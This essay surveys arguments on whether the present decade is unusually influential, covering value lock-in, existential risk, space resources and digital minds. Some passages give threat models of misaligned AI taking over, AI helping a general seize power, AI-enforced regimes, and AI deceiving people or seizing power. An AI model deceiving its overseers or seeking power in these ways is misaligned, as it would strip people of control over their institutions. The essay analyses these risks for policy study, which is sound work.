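A singularity could further reduce the number of decades that rival this one in influence. Suppose it comes in 30 years and overturns property rights or strips governments of their power, so that today's owners and institutions can't pass anything on. Then the next two decades would be this decade's only rivals.

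| Comparison | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A million people among a hundred trillion | 1 in 100 million | More than 10 million |
| This century among 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1,100 |
| These 20 years among the next 1,000 | 1 in 50 | Between 5 and 6 |
| This decade among three before a singularity | 1 in 3 | None |

Nobody knows the date of the singularity, so the prior should be an average over the possible dates, as in Mogensen's calculation. If there is a 10% chance that an early singularity stops the transfer of resources in 30 years, and otherwise the transfer can go on for 1,000 years, the prior for this decade is 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1/100, or about 4%. Without the chance of an early singularity, it would be 1%.

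The last row of the table is also the least impressive, because this decade could be more influential than two others without anyone being able to achieve much in it. And if savings do survive a singularity, later periods are again candidates for the most influential. Still, most people alive now can expect to be alive in all three decades, so it hardly matters for premise 2 which of the three is the most influential.

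### Whether later people will know more

MacAskill's second argument against the hinge claim rests on the growth of moral and scientific knowledge, not on a prior. He compares people today with a well-educated European of 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium. This European thought slavery natural and knew of hardly any threat to humanity's survival, let alone one he could reduce. If he had money to spend on improving the world, we would want him to pass it on to us. The gap between us and people in 1920 or 1970 is smaller, but the same reasoning applies. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics, which asks among other things how good it is for more people to exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book.

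On this view, influence has grown mainly because knowledge has grown. Knowledge will presumably keep growing, so people in 2200 should be more influential than people today. Parfit himself thought that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, and MacAskill sees a tension between that belief and the hinge claim.

Influence depends on more than knowledge, which weakens the argument. A commenter on the 2019 post noted that the first people to work on a problem often achieve far more per person than later ones. Founding a field such as AI safety does more good per person than making an established field 1% larger, and eradicating smallpox was more cost-effective than most health programmes available now. By the time more people understand a problem, the most valuable work may already be done. The same commenter doubted that people in the past were as ignorant as MacAskill suggests, since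 Turing and Good discussed the dangers of thinking machines decades before anyone worked on them.

Mogensen doubts that there is a trend. MacAskill shows that people today are better placed than people in 1600, but he says little about whether people in 1600 were better placed than people in 1200. Without such comparisons, MacAskill's evidence supports only the claim that the present is unusually influential compared with the past. The base-rate argument gives us reason to distrust that claim, because it implies that we live at a special time.

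Mogensen also argues that the trend, even if real, doesn't show whether to spend resources directly or invest them. Suppose that a unit of resources, spent directly, did 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1900 and 100 today, and that investing it would have done the same amount of good at each date. Direct influence would have risen a hundredfold, yet there would never have been a reason to prefer investing. To decide between the two, people need to know how the *difference* between them has changed. They also need to know which activities count as direct spending and which as investment, and MacAskill's definition leaves this unclear. He counts recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count founding a lasting religious tradition as direct spending.

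Another question is whether later people will have better values or only different ones. *Some initial thoughts* suggests that what looks like moral progress may be moral fashion, since societies closer to our own in time are bound to seem more enlightened to us. MacAskill, who leans towards thinking there are moral truths to discover, conceded in 2019 that people who reject this view have more reason to act on their own values while they can. For example, the Victorians might have preferred a clumsy attempt to promote their own values to a skilful attempt to promote ours.

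A singularity within decades would make people better informed much sooner. If a century of research happens in ten years, someone who waits until the 2040s might learn as much as someone who would otherwise have waited until the 2130s. But the comparison with 1600 works only because the people who came to know more were also free to act on what they knew. That might not be true after a singularity if AI systems or a small group of people had taken control. In the earlier formula for waiting, a singularity raises *r*, the chance of choosing well later, but may lower *p*, the chance that the choice is still open. MacAskill's argument therefore loses most of its force for choices that will close, but keeps it for choices that will stay open.

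### Growth that cannot continue

MacAskill thinks economic growth is the strongest reason to consider the present unusual. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, has made this argument most fully. In *This Can't Go On*, he argues that growth of a few percent a year, which people have become used to, is very rare in human history and cannot last. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years, or several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replies to readers who objected that creativity could improve life indefinitely without using more material.

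Growth matters for influence because any new technology could be decisive, such as a weapon that could kill everyone, and people who invent faster reach such technologies sooner. MacAskill accepts this and reasons that anyone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in the period of fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within a span of about 10,000 years around the present.

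MacAskill replies that the argument gives no reason to favour this century over others in the next few millennia. If fast growth continues for another 82 centuries and the 10% is split equally among them, this century gets about 0.12%.

Karnofsky's series *Most important century* uses AI to close this gap. He argues that growth has sped up over the long run and that AI could speed it up again, in which case humanity might reach the limits of what is possible before this century ends. All of the 10% would then belong to the present century, about 80 times its share in the slow case. His conclusion depends heavily on premise 1. If AI does not accelerate growth, his figures show little more than that we live in a remarkable era several thousand years long. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he says there is a "really good chance" that this century is the most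 important, or at least very high on the list.

MacAskill's second reply is that fast change makes long-term plans unreliable, so people who care about the distant future lose the advantage that patience gives them in stable times. A singularity makes this reply stronger. If a society goes through a century of change in ten years, a foundation's 200-year plan may be out of date before its first grants take effect.

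A related argument is that people are unusually influential while everyone still lives on one planet. The population is tiny compared with that of a civilisation spread across the stars, so any given sum of money is an unusually large share of total resources, and a message can reach almost anyone at once. MacAskill thinks this should shift people's views considerably. He also thinks the single-planet period may last for thousands or tens of thousands of years, in which case the argument again gives no reason to think this century is special. Superintelligence could end that period far sooner if, as Bostrom and colleagues expect, it made it possible to send self-replicating craft into space.

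MacAskill's emphasis has changed since his paper came out as a book chapter in 2022. In the paper he called the rapid growth of the last 250 years anomalous, said it could well slow down, and concluded that altruists should generally invest for the benefit of better-informed successors. By 2025, when he and Moorhouse wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he thought a compressed century was likely and wanted people to start preparing immediately. The two works do not contradict each other outright, since people can have urgent work this decade without being among the million most influential people ever. But several of MacAskill's replies to the growth and single-planet arguments relied on a long, slow future, and he now thinks a fast one is more likely.

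### Whether the danger would pass

The time of perils gives people alive now unusual influence only if risk is high today and low afterwards. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much depends on the assumption that risk will be low later. Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence will grow explosively, but in this paper he grants that present risk may be very high.

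His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk of a catastrophe that ends everything. If that risk is 20%, humanity can expect about four more centuries after this one, or five if it survives this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of gaining those five centuries, which is worth 0.1 of a century. If the risk were 2% in every century, survival would be worth 50 centuries, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add only 0.2 of a percentage point, so the gain would again be 0.1 of a century. In general, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* centuries, however high the risk is.

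Surprisingly, a greater danger does not necessarily make prevention more valuable. Prevention saves more lives this century when the danger is greater, but if the danger never goes away, the people it saves soon face the same risk again. A persistent risk of extinction also limits how long lock-in is likely to last. If each century carried a 20% risk of extinction, a constitution that nobody could ever repeal would govern for only a few centuries on average.

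The value is much higher if the danger passes. The table gives the value of the same cut, from 20% to 18% in this century alone, measured in centuries of human life at today's value. It uses Thorstad's formula, and all the figures are his except those for a single dangerous century.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
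|---|---|---|---|
| This century only | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Two centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| Ten centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| Fifty centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| For ever | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The same action can be worth 2,000 times as much in the best case as in the worst, even though people face the same risk today in both. It is worth that much only if the dangerous period is short and the future after it is very safe. A short dangerous period adds little to the action's value if the later risk is still 1% a century, as does a very safe future if humanity has to get through fifty dangerous centuries first.

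Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting risk to fall and finds none of them convincing. First, Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how. Thorstad calculates that even merging the larger countries into a single state would give each at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, because many of them already contain a twentieth of the world's people. Second, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. His model treats consumption as the source of danger, but the risks that most worry pessimists come from new technology. The third hope is that people will settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century, and a colony on Mars would do little to stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the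 Earth.

Thorstad mentions a fourth reason in a footnote but sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. Advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This possibility is the most important one for the argument about a singularity because it would bring the greatest danger and the end of the danger within a few decades of each other, as in the top row of the table.

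Others think Thorstad is too pessimistic about the later risk. A commenter on a forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* noted that even a 0.01% risk per century leaves humanity almost no chance of surviving for ten billion years, and that engineers routinely make aircraft and computers thousands of times more reliable. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of lasting a billion years.

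This uncertainty favours acting on the risk. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% for ever, and sees a 10% chance that the danger will last two centuries and the risk will then fall to 0.01%. They should value the cut at 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 160, or about 16 centuries. Thorstad's objection shows that high risk alone does not make the present decisive, but a modest chance that the danger will pass restores most of the case for thinking that it is.

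The calculation assumes that each century after the danger is worth as much as this one. An authority strong enough to hold the risk at 0.01% for a million years would also be very hard to remove, and if it governed badly, those centuries could be worth much less.

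## Whether choices made now would last

Thorstad's most hopeful case requires risk to stay low for an extremely long time, and an authority that keeps it low might have to last as long. No state has lasted more than a few thousand years, and most have fallen much sooner. Anyone who accepts premise 3, that what people settle now may last, has to explain why the future would differ from this record.

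Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed explanation of how choices made now could last. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With AGI, they argue, people could build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about whether anybody would. MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calling it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will shape the future for about as long as civilisation exists. Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century also relies on lock-in, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

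### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in when most of the uncertainty about it disappears, leaving far fewer plausible outcomes than before. This definition covers rulers who could change their policy but never will, whom a definition based on what is possible would miss. Its drawback is that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision that nobody revisits from the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a good argument.

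Path dependence is a weaker idea, because it requires only that an earlier choice, which could have gone otherwise, shaped what came later. Jedlička gives the example of American railways, which used more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War. The Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Replacing it today would be very expensive, but a determined government could do it.

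Something can also last without being locked in or path-dependent. A monarchy may survive for a thousand years because each generation decides to keep it, although any of them could have abolished it. People will presumably always use arithmetic, but not because of any decision made this century. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* therefore rates an event's persistence separately from its contingency, which is roughly how far the outcome depended on that event. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* illustrates the distinction.

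Extinction fits the definition of lock-in, but MacAskill doubts that it is as special as many people who care about the distant future believe. They treat it as the only event whose effects are sure to last. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were one half, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, much as the outcome of a contest between two great powers does.

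### Why regimes fall

People who try to control the future have always run into the same obstacles. They die, and their successors want other things. Their soldiers may change sides, and their neighbours may invade. New technology also disrupts the existing order. Farming, for example, probably favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread.

The evidence is mixed on which obstacle matters most. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. This suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons before old age would end their rule.

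MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles into a slot. Past upheaval is evidence of future upheaval only if its causes continue, and advanced AI might remove them.

### Preserving the original values

Written laws preserve very little of the judgement of the people who wrote them. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind instead, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. When a new dilemma arose, officials could start a fresh copy and ask it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

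Digital copying also solves the problem of gradual corruption. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance of containing an error at a given point, independently of the others. If a computer compares three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03%. With nine copies, it is about one in 80 million. A fire or an earthquake could damage all the copies in one building, so the institution would keep copies on several continents.

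This part of the argument assumes that a stored mind can learn about a changed world without changing its values. But it has to learn many new facts before judging a new case, and those facts might alter what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and comparing their answers. If the answers still differed, a very cautious institution could avoid the question, or even ban the research that raised it.

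### Replacing human supporters

Every ruler depends on soldiers and officials, and falls if enough of them refuse orders. If loyal AI systems did these jobs, nobody would be in a position to refuse. MacAskill describes a dominant power that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and puts its machine army and police under that constitution. From time to time it reloads the original AGI to check that later versions have not drifted. He also imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself.

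The regime might not need to watch the population closely if it could choose the preferences of new AI citizens, and eventually of human children, because it could create people who sincerely supported it. MacAskill worries that even in a free society, each generation might design the next to share its moral views, which would end a major source of moral progress.

Surveillance by AI could become affordable. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, running one AI observer day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year, and running one for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion, seven times the world's annual output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be about 7% of that output. They think far less surveillance would be enough, and that its main purpose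 would be to stop people from building devastating weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

All this assumes that somebody solves alignment. That would be easier here than usual, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could ban any faster, less reliable competitor. If nobody solves it, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which would hardly leave the future open to human choice either.

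### Binding promises and absent rivals

Rival powers often fail to make agreements that would benefit both, because neither can trust the other to keep its word. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI "treaty bots" could enforce such an agreement indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. A single country could also bind itself, for instance to retaliate against a nuclear attack even when retaliation would do it further harm. These commitments work only if each side can inspect the other's AI systems well enough to know what they will do, and be sure the other isn't hiding any. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given future advances in understanding how AI systems work.

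A locked-in state could still lose a war. The simplest way to remove this danger is to have no other states. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion could leave only one state without any agreement, because a small lead can soon become decisive when growth is accelerating rapidly. Alternatively, many states could survive if defence became much easier than attack. Their borders at that point might then last indefinitely, as might the first claims on other star systems.

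Finnveden and colleagues' main claim about stable institutions assumes that a large majority of the world's powers agree to set one up. The philosopher Eric Schliesser finds this far-fetched and points out in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) that it makes the danger a possible effect of something close to world peace. His objection counts against a world constitution that the great powers adopt by consent, but it doesn't rule out conquest, or a single country that locks in its own regime and keeps its share of power.

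### From ten years to a million

A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. If its leaders could make themselves secure for ten years, they could use those years to become secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks a regime may already be able to reach it, well before anyone can build a permanent institution.

How long such a regime lasts depends on whether its risk of falling keeps shrinking. The table compares three regimes, each with a 10% risk of falling in its first decade.

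| Risk after the first decade | Chance of lasting 1,270 years | Chance of lasting 1.3 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | About 1 in 650,000 | Effectively zero |
| 10% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 48% | 17% |
| Halves with each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 81% | 81% |

The first row resembles ordinary politics, in which a government that has survived for a century can still fall in the next decade. In the third row, nearly all the risk of the regime falling comes in the first few decades. If the third row is realistic, the best time to prevent a lock-in is early, when the regime still looks like an ordinary government with unusually good security.

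### Three historical cases

No past regime had AGI, so history cannot show whether lock-in is feasible. It can show what made earlier institutions last or fail.

The US Constitution has been in force since 1789. MacAskill thinks the founders may turn out to have shaped the very distant future, if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds AGI-enforced institutions on their liberal ideals. But the Constitution has lasted partly because people could change it, and one of its 27 amendments abolished slavery. The founders protected three provisions from amendment. They protected the clauses on slave imports and direct taxes only until 1808. The third protection, which prevents an amendment from taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent, is still in force, although the largest state now has more than 60 times as many people as the smallest.

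Copyists have preserved the text of the Bible remarkably well, but interpretations of it have changed. Medieval church authorities read it as forbidding loans at interest, which few churches object to today. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can now establish what the Bible's authors would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions, but its answers would have an effect only if whoever held power asked for them and obeyed them.

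Hitler planned a "Thousand-Year Reich", but other states defeated it after 12 years. German soldiers were still fighting when Berlin fell, so greater loyalty would not have saved the regime, and neither would perfect records. This suggests that the case for lock-in depends heavily on having no strong rivals.

### What could still end a lock-in

Natural disasters are a smaller threat than they seem. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for natural existential risk would give an institution about a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, because it could run on nuclear power if the sky darkened and would not catch diseases. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about cyberattacks, since a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power.

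Social upheaval could stop a lock-in before it is complete. Disruptive technology has met organised resistance before, as when English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies in a similar way, between groups whose livelihoods depend on it and groups that have lost work or independence because of it. Resistance is most likely to succeed while a regime still needs human workers and soldiers, because strikes and mutinies achieve much less once machines do those jobs.

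In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal rulers would have stable values. He notes that cities and firms can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal, and that software can be copied forever but still "rots" as the world around it changes. He also finds it easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. He thinks one power could dominate only if a single AI improved extremely fast, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects aliens to arrive and compete with it in roughly a billion years.

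His examples show that a long life is not enough. But no firm has been able to restart its founders from a backup and have them inspect their successors. Finnveden and colleagues admit that the least certain part of the theory is whether such checks would work. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and gives up growth and new technology if necessary. Unless aliens interfere, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, but they consider only a probability of at least 20% well supported.

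The people in control might also decide to end the arrangement. A dictator could give up power, and most people might refuse to build an institution that they could not later change. If careful moral reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, societies that kept reflecting would converge wherever they started, and early choices would matter much less. Only institutions that stopped reflecting could then keep very different values. Even MacAskill expects the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, so most of it would remain in 2100.

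### Keeping decisions reversible

A law that lasts a million years does 50,000 times as much good or harm as one that lasts 20 years, if its effect each year is the same. Since duration multiplies both equally, it justifies caution only when people are unsure which laws are good. If laws expire after 20 years unless renewed, legislators can keep the good ones and drop the bad ones after a single term, but they can't drop a permanent law that turns out to be bad.

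For this reason, avoiding irreversible mistakes matters more than finding the best possible constitution now. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that open-minded values are the better ones to lock in, but that "removing the risk of value lock-in altogether is even better" (quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them. They could lapse after 20 years or after computers had done a set amount of work. The second limit would bring the review forward if AI compressed a century of change into a decade.

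Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, set a precedent by starting under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones opened five years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. An expiry date can therefore make an agreement easier to reach as well as to correct.

If later people can reverse our choices, they can also abandon good rules. Suppose a good law came up for renewal every 20 years, with a 1% chance each time that legislators would drop it by mistake. If nobody ever restored it, the law would last about 2,000 years on average. That may be acceptable for a tax but not for a ban on weapons that could end civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think some stability may be necessary to prevent a worse lock-in later. They suggest institutions that resist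 change except by a few approved means, such as democratic votes.

To keep options open, MacAskill has suggested international limits on any one country's population and a long period of worldwide reflection before any irreversible step. Hanson objects that a body powerful enough to enforce these measures could itself take over and fix its own values, and he expects values to converge faster under central regulation than under open competition. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in, but Hanson says MacAskill never considers the danger posed by a body that could enforce his own proposals.

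The objection is strong against a world regulator and weaker against an expiry clause, which a national parliament can write into its own laws. But such a clause works only if the people whose power it would end cannot ignore it. If the army and police are AI systems, whether those people can ignore it depends on whether developers have built the systems to stop obeying a government whose mandate has expired.

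## Which decisions can be left until later

Many decisions can wait, but the fourth premise of the argument is that some can't. For example, before an AI army exists, somebody has to decide whether it will obey a government whose mandate has expired.

### The case for deferral

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats what it calls "punting" as the main objection to early preparation. The argument is that many of the problems superintelligence would bring will arise only after somebody has built it, when it will be either misaligned or aligned. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and earlier rules about asteroids or votes for AI systems will make no difference. If it is aligned, it can work on these problems far better than anyone can today. Either way, working on them now wastes effort that could go to alignment. The argument is appealing partly because it seems to work however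 likely alignment is.

The argument for waiting is right for some tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching by hand for drug candidates, the compounds that might become medicines. Suppose researchers find 10 good candidates a year and would find 20 with twice the money. If an AI system that finds 1,000 a year arrives in five years, the extra money will have produced 50 more candidates by then, which the AI would have found in under three weeks. The money would still help patients who got a new drug a few years sooner, but it would do little for anyone after that.

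Decisions about nanotechnology can also wait, at least for machines that build objects molecule by molecule. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect these late in an intelligence explosion, along with technology for reshaping what people want. Anyone who drafted a nanotechnology treaty today would be guessing about machines that nobody knows how to build, and superintelligent advisers should be available before the machines are. But synthetic biology might offer a short route to the machines. If it did, they could arrive before the advisers, which would be dangerous because they might produce mirror-image bacteria, against which the immune system has little defence. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want at least a few people to become experts now, because developments in these technologies could affect other problems.

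### When deferral fails

Deferral works only if good advice arrives before the problem does, and if the people in charge can get it and will follow it.

A problem may arrive before the AI that could help solve it. An AI system could be good enough to help a general seize a country before any system is good enough to show citizens how to stop him. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than a takeover by AI alone, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have power. If the general succeeds, he also controls the superintelligence that comes later, and nobody else can use it to restore the constitution. Asking only whether the superintelligence is aligned would miss this danger, since it would be perfectly aligned with the general.

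A chance to act may also pass early. For example, governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how many drones they build later. Some agreements between rivals are possible only while neither side knows who will win.

Some work is slow no matter how good the advice is. A superintelligent lawyer could draft a treaty in seconds, but governments would still have to negotiate and ratify it. Presidents and chief executives usually serve for several years, so the people in office when an intelligence explosion starts may still be there when it ends. Their decisions will depend partly on what they learned before it started.

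Early work can also change who gets AI advice and what kind they get. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. If a ministry needs two years to approve a secure system and the critical period lasts one year, it will make its most important decisions without that system.

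Even excellent advice may have no effect. Researchers have known for decades about better voting methods than having each voter pick one candidate and electing whoever gets the most votes. But in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill finds that hardly any major institution has adopted them, because changing the voting method changes who has power. A more intelligent adviser would not remove that obstacle.

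These conditions can be turned into four questions to ask about any decision:

1. Will the problem arrive before AI that can help with it?
2. Will the chance to act close before then?
3. Does the work take longer than the warning people are likely to get?
4. Would early work change who gets AI advice, or how good the advice is?

If all four answers are no, the decision can wait. If any answer is yes, the next step is to find the smallest part of the decision that can't wait. In the earlier formula for waiting, the first three questions concern *p*, the chance that the choice is still open later. The fourth concerns *r*, the chance of choosing well at that point.

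Almost any campaigner can claim that a window is closing, so a yes needs a date or a mechanism to support it.

### Space resources

The Sun gives off more than a billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so a company that captured one millionth of the Sun's output would have over a thousand times the energy of all the sunlight that falls on Earth. The forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* concludes that whoever owns a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun controls the future, because Earth's whole economy could not compete.

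A small lead could be enough to win this prize. Suppose two countries have industries in space that double every year, and one country starts three years before the other. The leader's industry will be eight times as large as its rival's when the rival starts, and that ratio will hold as long as both grow at that rate. If the industries double every six months, it will be 64 times as large. The leader wouldn't have to attack anyone or make anyone poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which is still powerful largely because of land it took centuries ago, partly with better weapons.

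The same authors calculate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every galaxy within reach, at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. They think a settled star system would probably be easy to defend, so the first to arrive might keep it indefinitely. MacAskill expects the default rule to be "seizers keepers". He thinks the first launches may come only a few years after leaders start to take space settlement seriously.

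The chance to act may end early, but most questions about how to use and share space can still wait. MacAskill asks, for example, whether everyone, including people not yet born, should get an equal share of the galaxies, and how much people should leave untouched as a nature reserve. He admits that he has no good answers. Superintelligent advisers might help with all of these questions, unless someone has already settled them by reaching the galaxies first.

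For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a time or without widespread approval. This could be one clause in the next space treaty, perhaps with an exception for missions that inspectors confirm are scientific. Governments would give up almost nothing by signing, since none of them can launch such a probe yet. A delay of 50 years would also make little difference, because the probes would take up to 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies, and the delay would add only about one part in 600 million to that time.

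A country that gives up nothing by agreeing to the clause now may break it once it is able to launch. The clause will restrain that country only if others can detect a launch and are willing to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that, for resources inside the solar system, a clear breach of international law would make other countries more likely to step in while they still can. The same reasoning applies to probes, though a one-kilogram probe could be harder to notice than a mine on an asteroid. MacAskill thinks the world will probably not choose to delay the race for space resources. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* adds that delay is probably not the only useful strategy.

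A ban would also need a replacement for when it ends. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent monitor. If a colony started to build a weapon that could destroy the universe, or to create suffering on a vast scale, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so enforcement would have to be local. The monitor would remain more powerful than the colony, prevent a short list of forbidden acts, and put a copy of itself on every further probe.

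The drawbacks are large. A bad list of prohibitions could last almost forever, and a fault shared by all the monitors could endanger every colony at once. Even the people who proposed the monitors would probably oppose them without strong guarantees that they would enforce only the narrow list. They also say that launches may have to wait until people have thought carefully about the design. The design can therefore wait for better advice, as long as no probes leave before it is ready.

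The 1967 Outer Space Treaty shows how long early rules can last. It bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, and it requires governments to authorise and supervise what private groups do in space, according to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*. Governments have left the treaty effectively unchanged for almost 60 years, and Universe Monitor's *Today’s space race could turn fatal* says it is best understood as a constitution.

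The gaps in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 have lasted as long as the treaty itself. Lawyers still disagree about which private uses of space resources would break it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 proposed an international system for exploiting lunar resources, but no major spacefaring country has ratified it. In 2015 the United States gave American companies the right to extract resources in space, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute. Governments could have closed the gap in 1967 at little loss to anyone, because nobody could mine the Moon then. Some companies and governments would now lose if it were closed.

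Negotiators have made slow progress since. Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports that delegations at the 2025 session of the UN's legal subcommittee on outer space still disagreed about what a "space resource" is and how to share the benefits. In April 2026 the chair of the working group on the subject promised a consolidated draft of recommended principles by early September and hoped for consensus by 2027, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. MacAskill and Moorhouse had expected major new agreements by around 2027, which was about right on the date, though recommended principles are not a treaty. One delegation told the United Nations session that the world needs no further binding agreements on the fundamental issues. Other meetings that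 year got stuck on whether to write "developing countries" or "countries in special situations", according to the Secure World Foundation.

### Digital minds

A digital mind is an AI system that might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Nobody knows whether any exist, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build vast numbers of AI systems before anyone finds out. Asking the systems won't settle the question, because companies have motives to train them to answer either way. Many customers want a companion, which is a reason to make a chatbot act as if it had feelings. But feelings would raise awkward questions about owning the chatbot, which is a reason to train it to deny having them or to say that it likes to serve.

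If some AI systems can suffer, they may do so while people wait for better advice, so some decisions about their welfare may have to come first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that, at a minimum, such systems should be able to express their interests accurately, refuse a task for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their situation. Lawmakers could adopt such standards without first agreeing on which systems are conscious. However, copying makes some familiar rights much weaker. If a system chose to quit, its owner could restore it from a backup made the day before, so a right to leave would also require a ban on reloading copies that objected.

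It is harder to postpone decisions about whether AI systems should have legal rights, such as the right to own property, make contracts, earn wages or sue people who harm them. MacAskill expects some of these decisions soon, because companies are already legal persons and businesses may find it convenient to give AI agents similar rights. Such rights might also make AI safer, because a system that can get some of what it wants by working and trading has less reason to deceive people or seize power. But property gives a system power too, which might make a takeover easier. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. MacAskill therefore recommends research, and thinks any early rules on AI rights should be explicitly temporary.

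Giving votes to AI systems raises a problem that no human electorate has faced, because an AI system can be copied. If a country with 200 million human voters gave one vote to each running copy, a system that started as a single copy and doubled every week would outnumber the humans after 28 weeks. If all the copies shared one vote instead, a copy that had run separately for ten years and come to disagree with the others would have almost no say.

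Legislators can leave the decision on whether to give AI systems the vote until later, because wrongly refusing it is easier to correct than wrongly granting it. Once AI voters were in the majority, the country could take away their votes only with their consent. Refusing is also risky, since people who benefit from owning AI systems may not want to give up that ownership. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so in his view such a mistake could affect most of the people who will ever live, counting digital beings as people.

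At least nine American state legislatures have already introduced or passed laws denying that AI systems can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, while Anthropic was calling the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, and Utah's denies it to plants and the weather, as *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes.

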